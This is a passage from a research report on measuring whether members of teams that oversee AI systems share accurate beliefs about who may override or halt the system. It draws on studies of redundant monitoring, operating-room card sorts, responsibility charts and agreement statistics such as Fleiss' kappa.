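*A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) suggests that gaps could be more dangerous than overlaps. If two people each think the other is responsible for a critical task, both may leave it undone, whereas if each thinks they are responsible themselves, both will take it on. Which is worse depends on the system's default. If nothing happens without a person's approval, a gap only causes delay, and an overlap could be worse. For example, two doctors might each approve a different drug for the same patient, and the drugs might interact.

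### Situation awareness, transactive memory and trust

A team can work well together in other ways and still not know who may act. Suppose a coding agent starts deleting customer records while three engineers are online. All of them can see what it is doing and expect it to finish within ten minutes. This up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what will happen next is called team situation awareness. They also know that one of them built the backup system and can say whether the records are recoverable. Knowing who knows what is called transactive memory. They also trust each other. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a positive outcome. The engineers can have all three and still not know which of them may halt the agent.

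It may even mislead them. The other two may assume that the engineer who built the backups also has authority over the agent, when she only has expertise. Trust may lead each of them to wait, confident that a colleague is dealing with the problem. Conversely, three engineers who know exactly who may halt the agent won't halt it if none of them notices the deletions.

Beliefs about authority are easier to measure in advance than situation awareness, which changes from minute to minute. An engineer's belief that only the team leader may halt the agent will probably be the same next week.

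### Agreeing on who decides while judging separately

Some researchers see agreement as a danger. Irving Janis's 1972 account of groupthink describes small, close-knit groups of competent people who make poor decisions. One symptom is that each member wrongly believes all the others support the decision. Banks likewise wants professionals to maintain working relationships that involve conflict.

These are arguments against agreeing too readily on what to decide, but overseers can agree on who decides and still reach their own conclusions about the output. For instance, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires in some cases that two people confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. Both people should know that rule, and each should examine the match without relying on the other.

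Independence is valuable because two people rarely miss exactly the same things. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 per cent of faulty components and misses 30 per cent. A second, equally skilled and completely independent inspector will miss 30 per cent of what the first one missed, which leaves 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Together they find 91 per cent, and a third independent inspector would raise this to 97.3 per cent. If the second inspector copies the first, the pair still finds only 70 per cent.

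McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) compared independent and collaborative checking in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Independent checkers still need to agree beforehand on what happens when their verdicts differ, or they will have to settle who has authority while a train is on the wrong route.

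Agreement on who decides can also do harm. If everyone on a ward believes that the doctor decides about alerts, the nurses may stop examining patients with alerts in mind, and the doctor loses information that only they could give her. The team may also agree on a bad rule. Agreement on authority is useful when the rule is sensible and people who do not make the decision still report what they see.

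### Experiments on redundant monitoring

Two people watching the same system may each pay less attention than they would alone, even when both have clear authority to intervene. Psychologists call this tendency to put less effort into a task when doing it with others "social loafing".

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people put less effort into monitoring when they share the task, which could cancel the benefit of a second monitor. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, one of which was to monitor an automated system and cross-check its work. Some monitored alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner and were told that only the team's performance would count. The rest also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

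People who shared the task without expecting individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, the pair did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as those working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier study with similar groups, also found that people sharing the task made fewer checks and that expecting feedback reduced the effect.

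*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) used the same kind of task and counted every check. Its 36 participants, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered supplies and changed coolant themselves, and watched an automated controller make 144 decisions, each of which they could verify by opening two sets of raw data. As one part of the design, the experimenters told some participants that they were solely responsible for watching the controller, and others that they shared this job with the person at the next workstation.

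People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while people working in pairs checked 85 each. Between them, the partners in each pair covered an average of 125 decisions. This was not significantly more than the 112 for a single person, but the sample was small, so the result does not prove that a second person added nothing. Two people who each checked as diligently as the solo participants, and chose their decisions independently, would have covered about 137. The pairs therefore seem to have lost around half of the possible gain to loafing. The controller never failed during the experiment, so the results show how often people checked but not what they would have caught.

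Pairs did much better in Cymek's 2024 experiments, in which people had only one task and worked one after the other. They searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector loafed. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent that two independent people would find at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over the whole session against 1.6 for people working alone.

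In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a partner. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. They found about three of the nine unmarked targets, as did people working alone. Pairs again found more of these targets than one person did, 67 per cent compared with 36 per cent.

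A second checker can therefore be well worth having. Cymek suggests that people may loaf more when they have other tasks to do, as in the chemical plant. Work on a busy ward is more like that than like an uninterrupted image search, so the more discouraging results may apply to ward staff.

Loafing can also occur when the other checker is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it detected. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, and those working alone found 4.2, although both groups searched almost the entire surface of the boards. An overseer who reviews an AI output is in much the same position as the students who followed the robot.

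These experiments show that a measure of agreement about authority can miss some oversight failures. A questionnaire confirmed that participants in the chemical plant experiment knew who was responsible for watching the controller. Partners would probably have agreed, correctly, on who might intervene, but they still checked less. Low agreement might still predict oversight failures, but a team with perfect agreement can fail because everyone expects someone else to look. An organisation can reduce this risk by requiring each person to record a separate check, instead of merely permitting either of them to make one.

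### Discretion left open on purpose

An organisation may prefer not to name a decision-maker for every situation. A hospital, for example, cannot foresee every patient's case, and always requiring a doctor's decision would cause delay whenever no doctor was free. It might therefore adopt a rule that whichever clinician is best placed to judge may decide what to do about an alert.

When a hospital deliberately lets staff decide who acts on an AI output, it can tell them so, and they can agree on how to use their discretion. For example, whoever examines the patient first might decide and then inform the others. If the hospital has instead forgotten to write a rule, some nurses will assume that they may act and others that they need permission. A hospital may also describe a vague rule as discretion because its managers would rather not choose, and the blame for a bad outcome may then fall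 on whoever happened to act.

Accuracy is harder to measure when a rule gives staff discretion over who decides. Two nurses may name different people without contradicting the rule, but the accurate answer is that the choice is open. Discretion can still leave a dangerous gap, because nobody will decide if every clinician thinks another is better placed to judge. A fallback can prevent this, such as a rule that the charge nurse decides if nobody has dealt with the alert after ten minutes.

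### How much of the scheme each member needs to know

A complete authority scheme with five roles, six actions and four kinds of AI output contains 120 permissions, before any conditions are added. Not every team member needs to know all of them. A bedside nurse, for example, has little need to know who may restart a server after an update.

Merry and colleagues note that team members' mental models may not need to overlap completely, and that complete overlap may not be best. One of their diagrams shows the models as three circles, where each pair overlaps but no area is common to all three. On a ward, for example, the nurse and the doctor might both know who may override an alert, the doctor and the engineer might know who may halt the system, and the engineer and the nurse might know who reports a fault. This is enough on most days. But if the system begins to issue false alerts for every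 patient at once, overriding, reporting and halting all become urgent together, and there is no rule that all three people know.

At a minimum, each member should know their own permissions and those of the people they hand work to or take over from. Everyone should also know who takes charge when a problem involves several roles, and who replaces that person at night or when they are ill. This minimum follows from how the work is divided, and researchers have not yet tested it on teams that oversee AI.

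The definition of shared understanding also affects whom an investigator should ask. If the engineer doesn't know who may override an alert for a single patient, his ignorance is usually harmless and should not lower the team's score. His ignorance would matter if nurses phoned him at night to ask whether they could ignore the alert.

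## How to elicit what each overseer believes

After deciding whom to ask, an investigator has to choose how to draw out and record their beliefs. Psychologists and management consultants use several methods, from sorting cards to pausing a simulation, and each records a different part of what someone believes about authority. The existing method closest to what an oversight team needs is a card sort that researchers in Auckland designed for operating-room staff.

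### The Momento card sort

In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016) used a computer program called Momento with 20 complete operating-room teams. Each team had two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician, grouped into surgical, nursing and anaesthesia subteams. The 120 clinicians were about to perform two simulated emergency abdominal operations, one for a stab wound and one for a perforated organ.

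To choose the tasks, the researchers watched ten real operations. They then asked experienced surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses to select tasks that were clinically important, happened routinely and could make a difference to the patient. This produced 20 tasks for each operation, 18 of them the same in both. They included checking that blood was available, making the incision and handing the patient over to the recovery staff.

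Before each operation, every participant read a description of the case and worked at a separate computer without talking to teammates. The program displayed the tasks as cards in random order, and participants dragged them into the order in which the tasks should happen. For each card, they also chose the subteam primarily responsible for ensuring that someone did the task. They could place tasks side by side or leave out any they thought unnecessary. The sort took an average of 11 minutes for the stab wound and 13 for the perforated organ, but the slowest participants needed about 35.

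Similarity within teams averaged 87 per cent for the order of tasks and 70 per cent for who was responsible. Of the 40 responsibility items (20 tasks in each operation), 26 scored below 80 per cent. Everyone agreed that the surgeons made the incision. The lowest score, 38 per cent, was for checking that the patient was in the best position on the table. For this task, 90 per cent of surgeons, 58 per cent of nurses and 53 per cent of anaesthesia staff named their own subteam.

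The 87 per cent agreement on order and 70 per cent on responsibility are not directly comparable, because Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues gave partial credit for order but not for responsibility. Two people who placed a card five positions apart still scored 74 per cent on that card, whereas two people who named different subteams scored zero. People who sorted at random would average 65 per cent for order and 33 per cent for responsibility. The teams were 63 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement on order, and 55 per cent on responsibility. They still agreed less about responsibility, but the gap is smaller than in the published averages.

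Participants also had to choose exactly one subteam for each task. Suppose all six members of a team believe that the three subteams share responsibility for positioning the patient. They can't give that answer, so each might name their own subteam. Of the 15 pairs of team members, only the three pairs within a subteam would match, and the team would score 20 per cent despite agreeing completely. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the split answers they found may reflect shared responsibility, and recommend that future versions let people select several subteams.

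Forced choice probably doesn't explain all the disagreement about positioning. The anaesthetist and the technician in the same team named the same subteam only about half the time, although they could both have named their own. But the study can't distinguish people who thought the job was theirs alone from people who thought they shared it. This distinction is essential for an oversight team because only the first belief can create an authority overlap.

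Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams*, used a less restrictive format. They asked 106 staff at three Dutch hospitals to rank four professions from most to least responsible for each of 23 tasks. If a nurse and a surgeon each rank their own profession first and the other's second, the rankings show that they nearly agree. Positioning the patient was again among the most disputed tasks, along with cancelling operations. Ranking suits responsibility better than permission, because people can hold responsibility to different degrees, whereas a nurse either may override an alert or may not.

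Both studies measured responsibility, which Verhoeff and colleagues note can mean either carrying out a task or being ultimately answerable for its completion. Neither meaning includes permission to overrule someone else. Momento also records responsibility by subteam, so even if everyone agrees that surgeons make the incision, their answers don't show whether the junior surgeon may start without the consultant. An adapted version would need questions about what each individual role is permitted to do.

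### Responsibility charts

Responsibility charting distinguishes several degrees of authority. Gilmore and Nelson's *Responsibility Charting in Corrections* describes how the Michigan Department of Corrections used the method after October 1976, when the department moved many decisions about probation, parole and administration from a central office to three regions. Gilmore wrote about the method again in a 1983 article with McCann.

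The chart lists decisions down the side and roles across the top. Working alone, each participant fills in the boxes with letters that show the part each role plays in each decision.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R (responsible) | Takes the initiative, works out the options and may recommend one |
| A (approve) | Signs off or vetoes the decision, or chooses among the options |
| C (consult) | Gives a view before the decision but has no veto |
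| I (informed) | Hears about the decision afterwards |
| Blank | Plays no part |
| DK | The participant doesn't know |

These codes can express the difference between the two accounts of Melissa Beebe's authority at UC Davis. The physician has an A in her account, but only a C or an I in the hospital's. A question with only "nurse" and "doctor" as possible answers would not distinguish approval from consultation.

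In Michigan, managers listed 35 decisions and removed verbs and other clues that might suggest the official answer. About 20 regional managers and central office staff then voted on what they thought the reorganisation plan intended. When they voted on leases, ten thought the central office still had to approve them, although the plan was meant to take such decisions away from it. Nine thought the regional administrator approved leases, but seven thought the administrator was only consulted.

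The organisers displayed the totals for one decision at a time, and the group discussed each decision until they agreed. The group decided that area managers would prepare leases and regional administrators would approve them. Gilmore and Nelson write that participants were uniformly enthusiastic, but Nelson was a deputy director of the department, and the article contains no figures on whether decisions improved.

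Comparing charts can reveal authority gaps. Suppose a supervising doctor believes she approves proposals to override alerts, while the nurses believe she reviews the alerts herself. She waits for their proposals while they wait for her to act first. Gilmore and Nelson write that this mismatch can cause inaction, with each side blaming the other.

Measuring agreement within teams would require some changes to the method. The Michigan voters were anonymous, which protected them from pressure by superiors, but the totals can't show which colleagues disagreed. The chart also doesn't specify conditions, so an entry such as "override of a sepsis alert" covers both a stable patient and one who is about to die. An investigator has to record the first votes before any discussion, because discussion changes people's beliefs. The codes also need care, because A usually stands for "accountable" in the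 RACI charts many companies use today, so a completed chart may not show who has permission to act.

### Paired ratings, concept maps and questionnaires

Other methods record how people connect ideas. With paired ratings, the investigator lists concepts from the team's work and asks each person to rate how closely each pair is related, for example from −4 to 4. A strong negative rating means that having more of one requires less of the other. Ten concepts make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so the list has to stay short.

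These ratings are hard to interpret for beliefs about authority. Two nurses might both rate "overriding an alert" and "calling the doctor" as strongly related, although one thinks she must call before overriding and the other thinks she may call afterwards. Their ratings would match even though they disagree about whether a nurse may act alone. Paired ratings are more useful for showing whether people see two parts of the work as connected at all.

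Concept maps can show the direction of a connection. Each person arranges a given set of concepts in a hierarchy or draws links between them. An overseer could draw an arrow from the nurse to the doctor to show how an alert moves up, and another from the doctor to the engineer. Comparing maps may reveal that the night staff don't know how an alert can reach the engineer. But an arrow from nurse to doctor could mean asking for approval, asking for advice or passing on news, so the investigator has to require a label on every link.

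In cognitive mapping, researchers build the map themselves from what people have said or written, without a preset list. This can reveal an unofficial decision-maker whom they would never have listed, but the result depends heavily on how they code the statements.

Card sorts can also be open-ended. *Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams*, a study protocol, describes open sorts, where participants create their own categories, and closed sorts, where the researchers supply them. The choice of subteams in Momento works like a closed sort. If overseers sorted a set of AI outputs openly, one overseer might make a pile called "things I can ignore" and a second pile called "things only the doctor can ignore". These categories would help an investigator write better questions, but overseers who invent different categories are hard to compare.

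Questionnaires about shared understanding are much quicker. The five-factor scale by van Rensburg and colleagues has 20 items, four each on equipment, task execution, interaction, team composition and timing. Every item begins "Team members have a similar understanding about…", and people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The interaction items are about communicating and sharing information, and none of the 20 is about who may make a decision.

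The scale measures perceived agreement, which can be high in a team that disagrees. The two engineers who unknowingly disagree about who may halt a coding agent could both give their team a 7. In a test with 100 workplace teams, members of the same team tended to give similar ratings, but the test didn't measure whether they held the same beliefs about any particular task.

van Rensburg and colleagues deliberately removed references to particular kinds of work so that any team could use the scale. Sinval, Aragão e Pina and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Referee Shared Mental Models Measure (RSMMM)*, instead wrote a scale for a single occupation. Its 13 items, which they tested on Portuguese football and futsal referees, cover such matters as the technology needed to make decisions during a game, how members' roles are related, and how to deal with incidents. Although refereeing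 consists largely of exercising authority, even this scale has no item about who may overrule whom. Sinval and colleagues also found that the 13 items formed a single factor, so the overall score can't separate beliefs about roles from beliefs about equipment.

Some researchers ask only one question. In *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, 80 Norwegian emergency teams, each made up of a dispatcher and two ambulance workers, marked a 100-millimetre line to show how far they had created a shared understanding of a mission. A single question suits busy people, but a low mark doesn't show what they misunderstood.

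An investigator could still add one perception item, such as "Team members have a similar understanding about who may halt the system", to a more detailed instrument. If team members rate this item highly but contradict each other about actual cases, their confidence is unfounded. Neither kind of measure should replace the other, since earlier research cited by van Rensburg and colleagues linked them to different team outcomes.

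### Interviews and paused simulations

Interviews can reveal why someone who has permission to act doesn't. In *Critical care nurses' experiences of caring challenges during post-resuscitation period*, nurses described being unsure which actions they could take without a physician's order. Some held back because they feared legal consequences, even when the physician was slow to give orders. One said that reliable sources assign certain tasks to nurses but some physicians resist this, so many nurses avoid an argument by doing nothing. A questionnaire might have recorded only whether that nurse knew the rule and missed the conflict with physicians.

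Interview answers are harder to compare than questionnaire answers. One nurse may talk about night shifts and another about medical students, and neither may mention the situation that later causes an accident. Asking every nurse the same follow-up questions makes their answers easier to compare but removes some of the freedom that makes interviews useful. Interviews work best before a questionnaire, to find the situations it should include, and afterwards, to explain surprising answers.

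*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a workshop on how people understand AI systems, lists several alternatives to an ordinary interview. In a think-aloud study, participants describe their thoughts as they work. In a teach-back, they explain the system to someone else. To use a teach-back to study authority, an investigator could ask an overseer to tell a new colleague what to do if an agent starts deleting files while the team leader is asleep. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. An investigator comparing teams should therefore use the same procedure in all of them.

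Researchers can also pause a simulated incident, blank the screens and have everyone answer questions separately before it resumes. Suppose three engineers are supervising a simulated coding agent when it begins to delete customer records. The researcher pauses the exercise, and each engineer writes down who may halt the agent at that moment. This captures what people believe under pressure and in specific circumstances, including who is online and what the agent may do without approval. A questionnaire completed at a desk may miss a belief that changes when the team leader stops answering messages.

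However, asking the question may remind an engineer that the agent can be halted. To make this less likely, the researcher can add pauses at uneventful moments and include questions on other subjects. Simulations are also expensive, and a team can work through only a few situations in a session.

It takes less work to ask just before the simulation starts. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* recommends giving participants a card sort or concept map after they learn the details of the case but before the team briefing. The answers show what people believed before the briefing, and researchers can watch whether the briefing corrects any differences. This matters for teams whose members have just met, such as the staff who happen to be on duty when an alert sounds.

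### Building an instrument for an oversight team

A questionnaire for overseers can combine Momento's approach, in which people answer separately about concrete cases, with the degrees of authority in a responsibility chart. It should also include questions about what respondents themselves are permitted to do and what they think their colleagues believe. The design below is an untested proposal.

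The investigator first records the official rule on who may act on AI outputs. The template of Gaube and colleagues has separate entries for an overseer's authority, such as the power to halt a system, and responsibilities, such as monitoring and escalation. It also covers decision protocols and reporting routes. Completing it for a radiology department would identify who can intervene. In one of their examples, a radiologist corrects a single report, a clinical lead suspends the AI system for certain conditions, and a governance committee limits its use to certain groups of patients.

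Two managers should then answer the planned questions separately, using the written rules. If they disagree on a question, the organisation has no settled answer to it, and the investigator can't score staff for accuracy on it. If a rule deliberately leaves a decision to staff, the investigator should note that in the answer key.

Next, the investigator chooses the decision situations, which are the concrete cases people will respond to. The investigator can search system logs for alerts that took a long time to get a response, overrides that somebody later reversed, and occasions when one person halted a system and another restarted it. Incident reports may explain what happened. Both sources miss harmful outputs that nobody challenged, so the investigator should also ask staff about times when they were unsure who could act. In *Team behaviour in interprofessional collaboration during trauma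 alerts*, radiographers who were asked about incidents described colleagues taking over their responsibilities, which led to arguments. A software log would probably not record such events.

If every case comes from an incident, the team will look more divided than it is in ordinary work. A set of twelve might include four routine cases, four based on incidents and four that are rare but dangerous, such as a system that suddenly issues false alerts for every patient. One or two cases should have answers that everyone ought to know. If several people get these wrong, they may have misunderstood the instructions, as one nurse did in the Momento study.

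People from every role then review the draft separately. Nurses may point out that the charge nurse is never on the ward at the time described, and engineers may point out that the system can't be halted for just one patient. Reviewers should also check that each case includes every fact that permission depends on. Otherwise two people may give different answers because they imagine different patients. Reviewers should preferably come from a ward or team that isn't being measured, since they will already have discussed the cases.

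The wording must not suggest an answer. "The nurse wants permission to ignore the alert" implies that she needs it. The following case avoids such clues:

*It is 3 a.m. The system has flagged a patient for sepsis, and the protocol calls for intravenous fluids. The nurse caring for her has examined her and thinks that the fluids could harm her. The patient is stable, and the hospital does not class the situation as an emergency. The doctor on duty is in the building but has not heard about the alert.*

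Respondents answer the four items below as if they were on shift in their usual role.

| Item | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who may act | Who has permission to withhold the fluids? Choose one answer each for the nurse caring for the patient, the charge nurse, the doctor on duty and the engineer on call. | May decide alone; may decide after consulting someone; may decide only with someone else's agreement; may not decide; don't know |
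| 2. Who must act | Who must make sure that somebody decides about the fluids before they start? | Any of the four roles, with more than one allowed; somebody else; nobody; don't know |
| 3. Whether you may act | Do you have permission to withhold the fluids? | Yes, and nobody else does; yes, and so does someone else; only with someone else's agreement; no; don't know |
| 4. What a colleague would answer | In item 1, what would the doctor on duty answer about the nurse? (Doctors predict the nurse's answer.) | The same answers as in item 1 |

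The first item separates two kinds of shared authority. A respondent might think that either the nurse or the doctor may decide alone to withhold the fluids, or that both must agree, so that either can prevent it.

The second item covers the problem in the hiring example, where several people may stop the scoring module but nobody has to.

The third item identifies authority gaps, where every member answers "no" or "don't know", and overlaps, where two or more answer "yes, and nobody else does". It also checks answers to the first item, because a nurse who says she has permission in one and not in the other has probably misread a question.

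The fourth item measures mutual awareness. Each overseer predicts the answer of just one important colleague, which keeps the task manageable. If each member of a five-person team predicted every other member's answer, the team would have to make 20 predictions per case.

"Don't know" should remain a separate answer throughout. A nurse who doesn't know whether she may withhold the fluids needs to find out, whereas one who wrongly believes she may not is unlikely to ask. Without a "don't know" option, the first nurse might guess or tick "may not decide", the same answer as the second. Some people will choose "don't know" to finish sooner, so the investigator should check whether anyone uses it for nearly every case.

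Small changes to a case can show what conditions people attach to authority. If the doctor in a second version hasn't answered the phone for ten minutes, a nurse who needed agreement in the first version may now believe she can act alone, while the doctor still believes she can't. Investigators can adapt the questions for software teams by describing an agent that is deleting files and asking who may halt it, who must, whether the respondent may, and what the team leader would answer.

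The need to keep the questionnaire short limits how many cases it can include. Each case requires seven answers, four for the first item and one for each of the others, so twelve cases require 84. Only about a fifth of the people Verhoeff and colleagues invited completed their questionnaire, and they suspected that its length discouraged people. Missing answers are a serious problem when measuring agreement within teams. If each member of a five-person team has an independent 80 per cent chance of replying, only about a third of the teams will be complete. Setting aside half an hour of working time and using fewer cases is better than emailing a long questionnaire.

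### Rehearsed answers, fear of blame and actual behaviour

Staff who have just completed compliance training may repeat a slogan such as "the clinician always decides". Concrete cases make this harder, particularly when several clinicians are present and respondents must say which one decides. The investigator should avoid testing people straight after training, unless she is evaluating the training, and should not circulate the cases beforehand. After the test, she can ask a few respondents to explain their answers. Someone who understands the rule should be able to say what would change if the doctor were unavailable.

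Fear of blame can lead people to understate or overstate their authority. A nurse who expects managers to see her response may write that she needs a doctor's agreement, because that seems safer than claiming the right to override an alert. If enough nurses do this, the results will show a gap that doesn't exist on the ward. A supervisor may claim more authority than she believes she has because answering "don't know" would make her look incompetent.

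Complete anonymity would help, but an investigator needs to know which answers come from the same team and to match each prediction to the colleague it concerns. An outside researcher can give each person a code and keep the list of names from the employer. If a team has only one charge nurse, her answers are still easy to recognise, so managers should receive only results that combine several teams. Respondents need to know before they start who will see their answers.

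Honest answers about permission may not predict what people do. A nurse can believe that she may withhold the fluids but give them anyway because she expects an argument with the doctor. Her answer about permission still records her belief correctly. To detect this difference, the investigator can ask separately what she would do and leave that answer out of the agreement score. The second answer is only a forecast, since few people can be sure how they would behave when tired and facing an angry colleague.

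After collecting answers, researchers can check them by staging one of the cases in a simulation and seeing who acts, who asks for approval and who waits. People who know they are being watched may follow the rules more closely than usual, or act more boldly because no real patient is at risk. Logs from ordinary work avoid this problem but don't show why someone acted. An entry may show that a nurse overrode an alert when the doctor had made the decision and asked her by phone to enter it.

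## Turning answers into a score

To compare teams, an investigator has to convert their answers into numbers. The formula matters because two teams can get the same score even if one is likely to let a harmful output through and the other to issue contradictory orders.

### Four overseers and three alerts

Suppose four people oversee a sepsis alert on a hospital ward: a bedside nurse, a charge nurse, a physician and an informatics lead, who manages the ward's clinical software. An investigator asks each person separately who may override the alert in three situations. In situation A, the alert calls for a drug that only a physician can prescribe. In B, the bedside nurse has examined the patient and thinks the fluids in the protocol could harm him. In C, the two nurses disagree about whether the alert is right.

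To keep the arithmetic short, each person names one role per situation, and everyone knows that the hospital gives each decision to a single person. A nurse who names herself is therefore claiming that she alone may make the decision.

All four name the physician in A. In B, two name the bedside nurse and two name the physician. In C, three name the charge nurse and one names the physician.

### Agreement between pairs

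The simplest score is the share of pairs who give the same answer. If *k*₁ of a team's *m* members give one answer, *k*₂ give another and so on, agreement in that situation is

*A* = [*k*₁(*k*₁ − 1) + *k*₂(*k*₂ − 1) + …] / [*m*(*m* − 1)]

Four people form six pairs, and the score for each situation is the fraction of pairs whose answers match. All six pairs match in A, so the score is 1. In B, two people named the nurse and two named the physician, which makes two matching pairs and a score of 2/6, or 0.33. In C, three people named the charge nurse, which makes three matching pairs and a score of 3/6, or 0.50. The mean over the three situations is 0.61.

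Some of these matches could be luck. If most answers in a questionnaire are "the physician", two people who tick boxes without reading will often match. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

*κ* = (mean *A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*E* is the agreement expected by chance. To find it, the investigator squares each answer's share of the total and adds the squares. The physician received 7 of the 12 answers, the charge nurse 3 and the bedside nurse 2, so *E* = (7/12)² + (3/12)² + (2/12)² = 0.43. Kappa is then (0.61 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so this team achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

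Kappa can be low despite near-total agreement when one role holds nearly all the authority. Suppose the four people each answer ten questions, and every answer names the physician except one, which names the bedside nurse. Mean pairwise agreement is 0.95, but chance agreement also rounds to 0.95, and kappa is −0.03. If nobody had named the nurse, the formula would divide zero by zero. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) mention this as a well-known paradox of such measures in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. It is a particular problem when measuring agreement about authority, because a team that always names the physician may simply know the rule. An investigator should therefore report the uncorrected agreement next to kappa and include situations in which the rule names different people.

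The paradox also makes fixed thresholds for kappa unreliable. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values above 0.6 count as "substantial" agreement, but Zapf and colleagues advise caution because kappa depends on how common each answer is. A ward where the physician decides almost everything could fall short of 0.6 because of a single differing answer.

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but can handle missing answers. It calculates chance agreement from the actual number of answers, while the formula for kappa assumes an infinite number. The difference is negligible in large samples, but in this tiny one alpha is 0.37.

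### The same agreement with a gap or an overlap

None of these scores depends on who gave which answer. The table shows two versions of B, each with two votes for the bedside nurse and two for the physician.

| Who answers | A | B with a gap | B with an overlap | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Physician | Physician | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse |
| Charge nurse | Physician | Bedside nurse | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse |
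| Physician | Physician | Bedside nurse | Physician | Charge nurse |
| Informatics lead | Physician | Physician | Physician | Physician |
| Written rule | Physician | Bedside nurse | Bedside nurse | Physician |

In the version with a gap, the bedside nurse and the physician each name the other. Nobody thinks they may override the alert themselves, so the patient probably gets the fluids. In the version with an overlap, both claim the decision, so the nurse might stop the fluids and the physician might order them again. The charge nurse and the informatics lead give the same answers in both versions.

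To detect the difference, the investigator has to count gaps and overlaps directly:

gap rate = situations with an authority gap / all situations

overlap rate = situations with an authority overlap / all situations

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the written rule. If *c* answers are correct, accuracy is *c* / (*mS*), where *S* is the number of situations. All four people are right in A, two are right in B, and only the informatics lead is right in C, so accuracy is 7/12, or 0.58. The team agrees more in C than in B (0.50 against 0.33) but is less accurate (0.25 against 0.50), because three people make the same mistake.

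Mutual awareness is the number of correct predictions of colleagues' answers divided by the total number of predictions. Suppose the two nurses and the informatics lead each predict the physician's answer, and the physician predicts the bedside nurse's. If they all expect their colleague to answer as they did, then in both versions they make four correct predictions in A, one in B and three in C, which gives 8/12, or 0.67.

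This looks respectable even though every prediction was wrong in the four cases where the two people disagreed. The investigator should therefore also report mutual awareness for those cases alone.

| Measure over A, B and C | B with a gap | B with an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise agreement | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mutual awareness | 0.67 | 0.67 |
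| Gap rate | 0.33 | 0 |
| Overlap rate | 0 | 0.33 |

An average therefore can't replace the pattern of answers. Even the gap and overlap rates don't identify the people involved, so an investigator needs to keep the full table of who named whom.

In C, it also matters who disagrees. Here it is the informatics lead, who would not normally deal with a single patient's alert, so the disagreement may have no effect. If the physician had disagreed instead and named himself, agreement would still be 0.50, but he and the charge nurse would both have claimed the decision, creating an overlap.

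### Tennis partners and married couples

Tennis doubles has the same two problems. Both players may leave the ball to each other, or both may go for it and get in each other's way. In *Do we agree on who is playing the ball?*, Raue, Dreiskämper and Strauss (2020) showed 29 men's doubles teams 35 rally clips that stopped 80 milliseconds before an opponent hit the ball. Each player imagined himself at the net and answered whether he would play the ball. He also imagined himself at the back and predicted whether his partner at the net would play it.

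The predictions matched the partners' answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing between yes and no. Pairs who had played together for longer did not score significantly better, but with only 29 teams the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The score also didn't correlate with questionnaire answers about how well the partners anticipated each other and knew each other's abilities.

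Raue and colleagues gave a clip zero points whenever the prediction and the answer differed. This scores a ball that nobody plays the same as a ball that both players go for. They could have counted the two separately, because they knew whether the player at the net had answered yes or no.

A much larger survey shows why the direction of a disagreement can matter. *Taking Power* (Annan, Donald and colleagues, 2019) uses interviews with 71,274 married couples in 23 African countries. Interviewers asked each spouse who usually decided on major household purchases. The answers differed in 47.5 per cent of couples. In 4.5 per cent, each spouse named the other, and in 3.4 per cent, each named himself or herself. In most of the remaining disagreements, one spouse said they decided jointly. The published percentages give a kappa of about 0.19, so couples agreed only a little more than chance would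 predict.

Annan and colleagues then compared two groups of couples who disagreed with couples who agreed that the husband decided. Where the wife claimed more say than her husband credited her with, girls under five were 4.7 percentage points less likely to be stunted, meaning too short for their age. Where she claimed less, the difference was only 2.3 points. These are associations, and the survey asked who usually decides, which may differ from who is entitled to. But recording only whether the spouses disagreed would have combined the two groups and hidden the difference between them.

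### Ratings, distances and networks

Researchers use other formulas when people give ratings instead of names. If team members rate a statement on a scale, such as how similar their understanding is, the within-group agreement index is a common choice:
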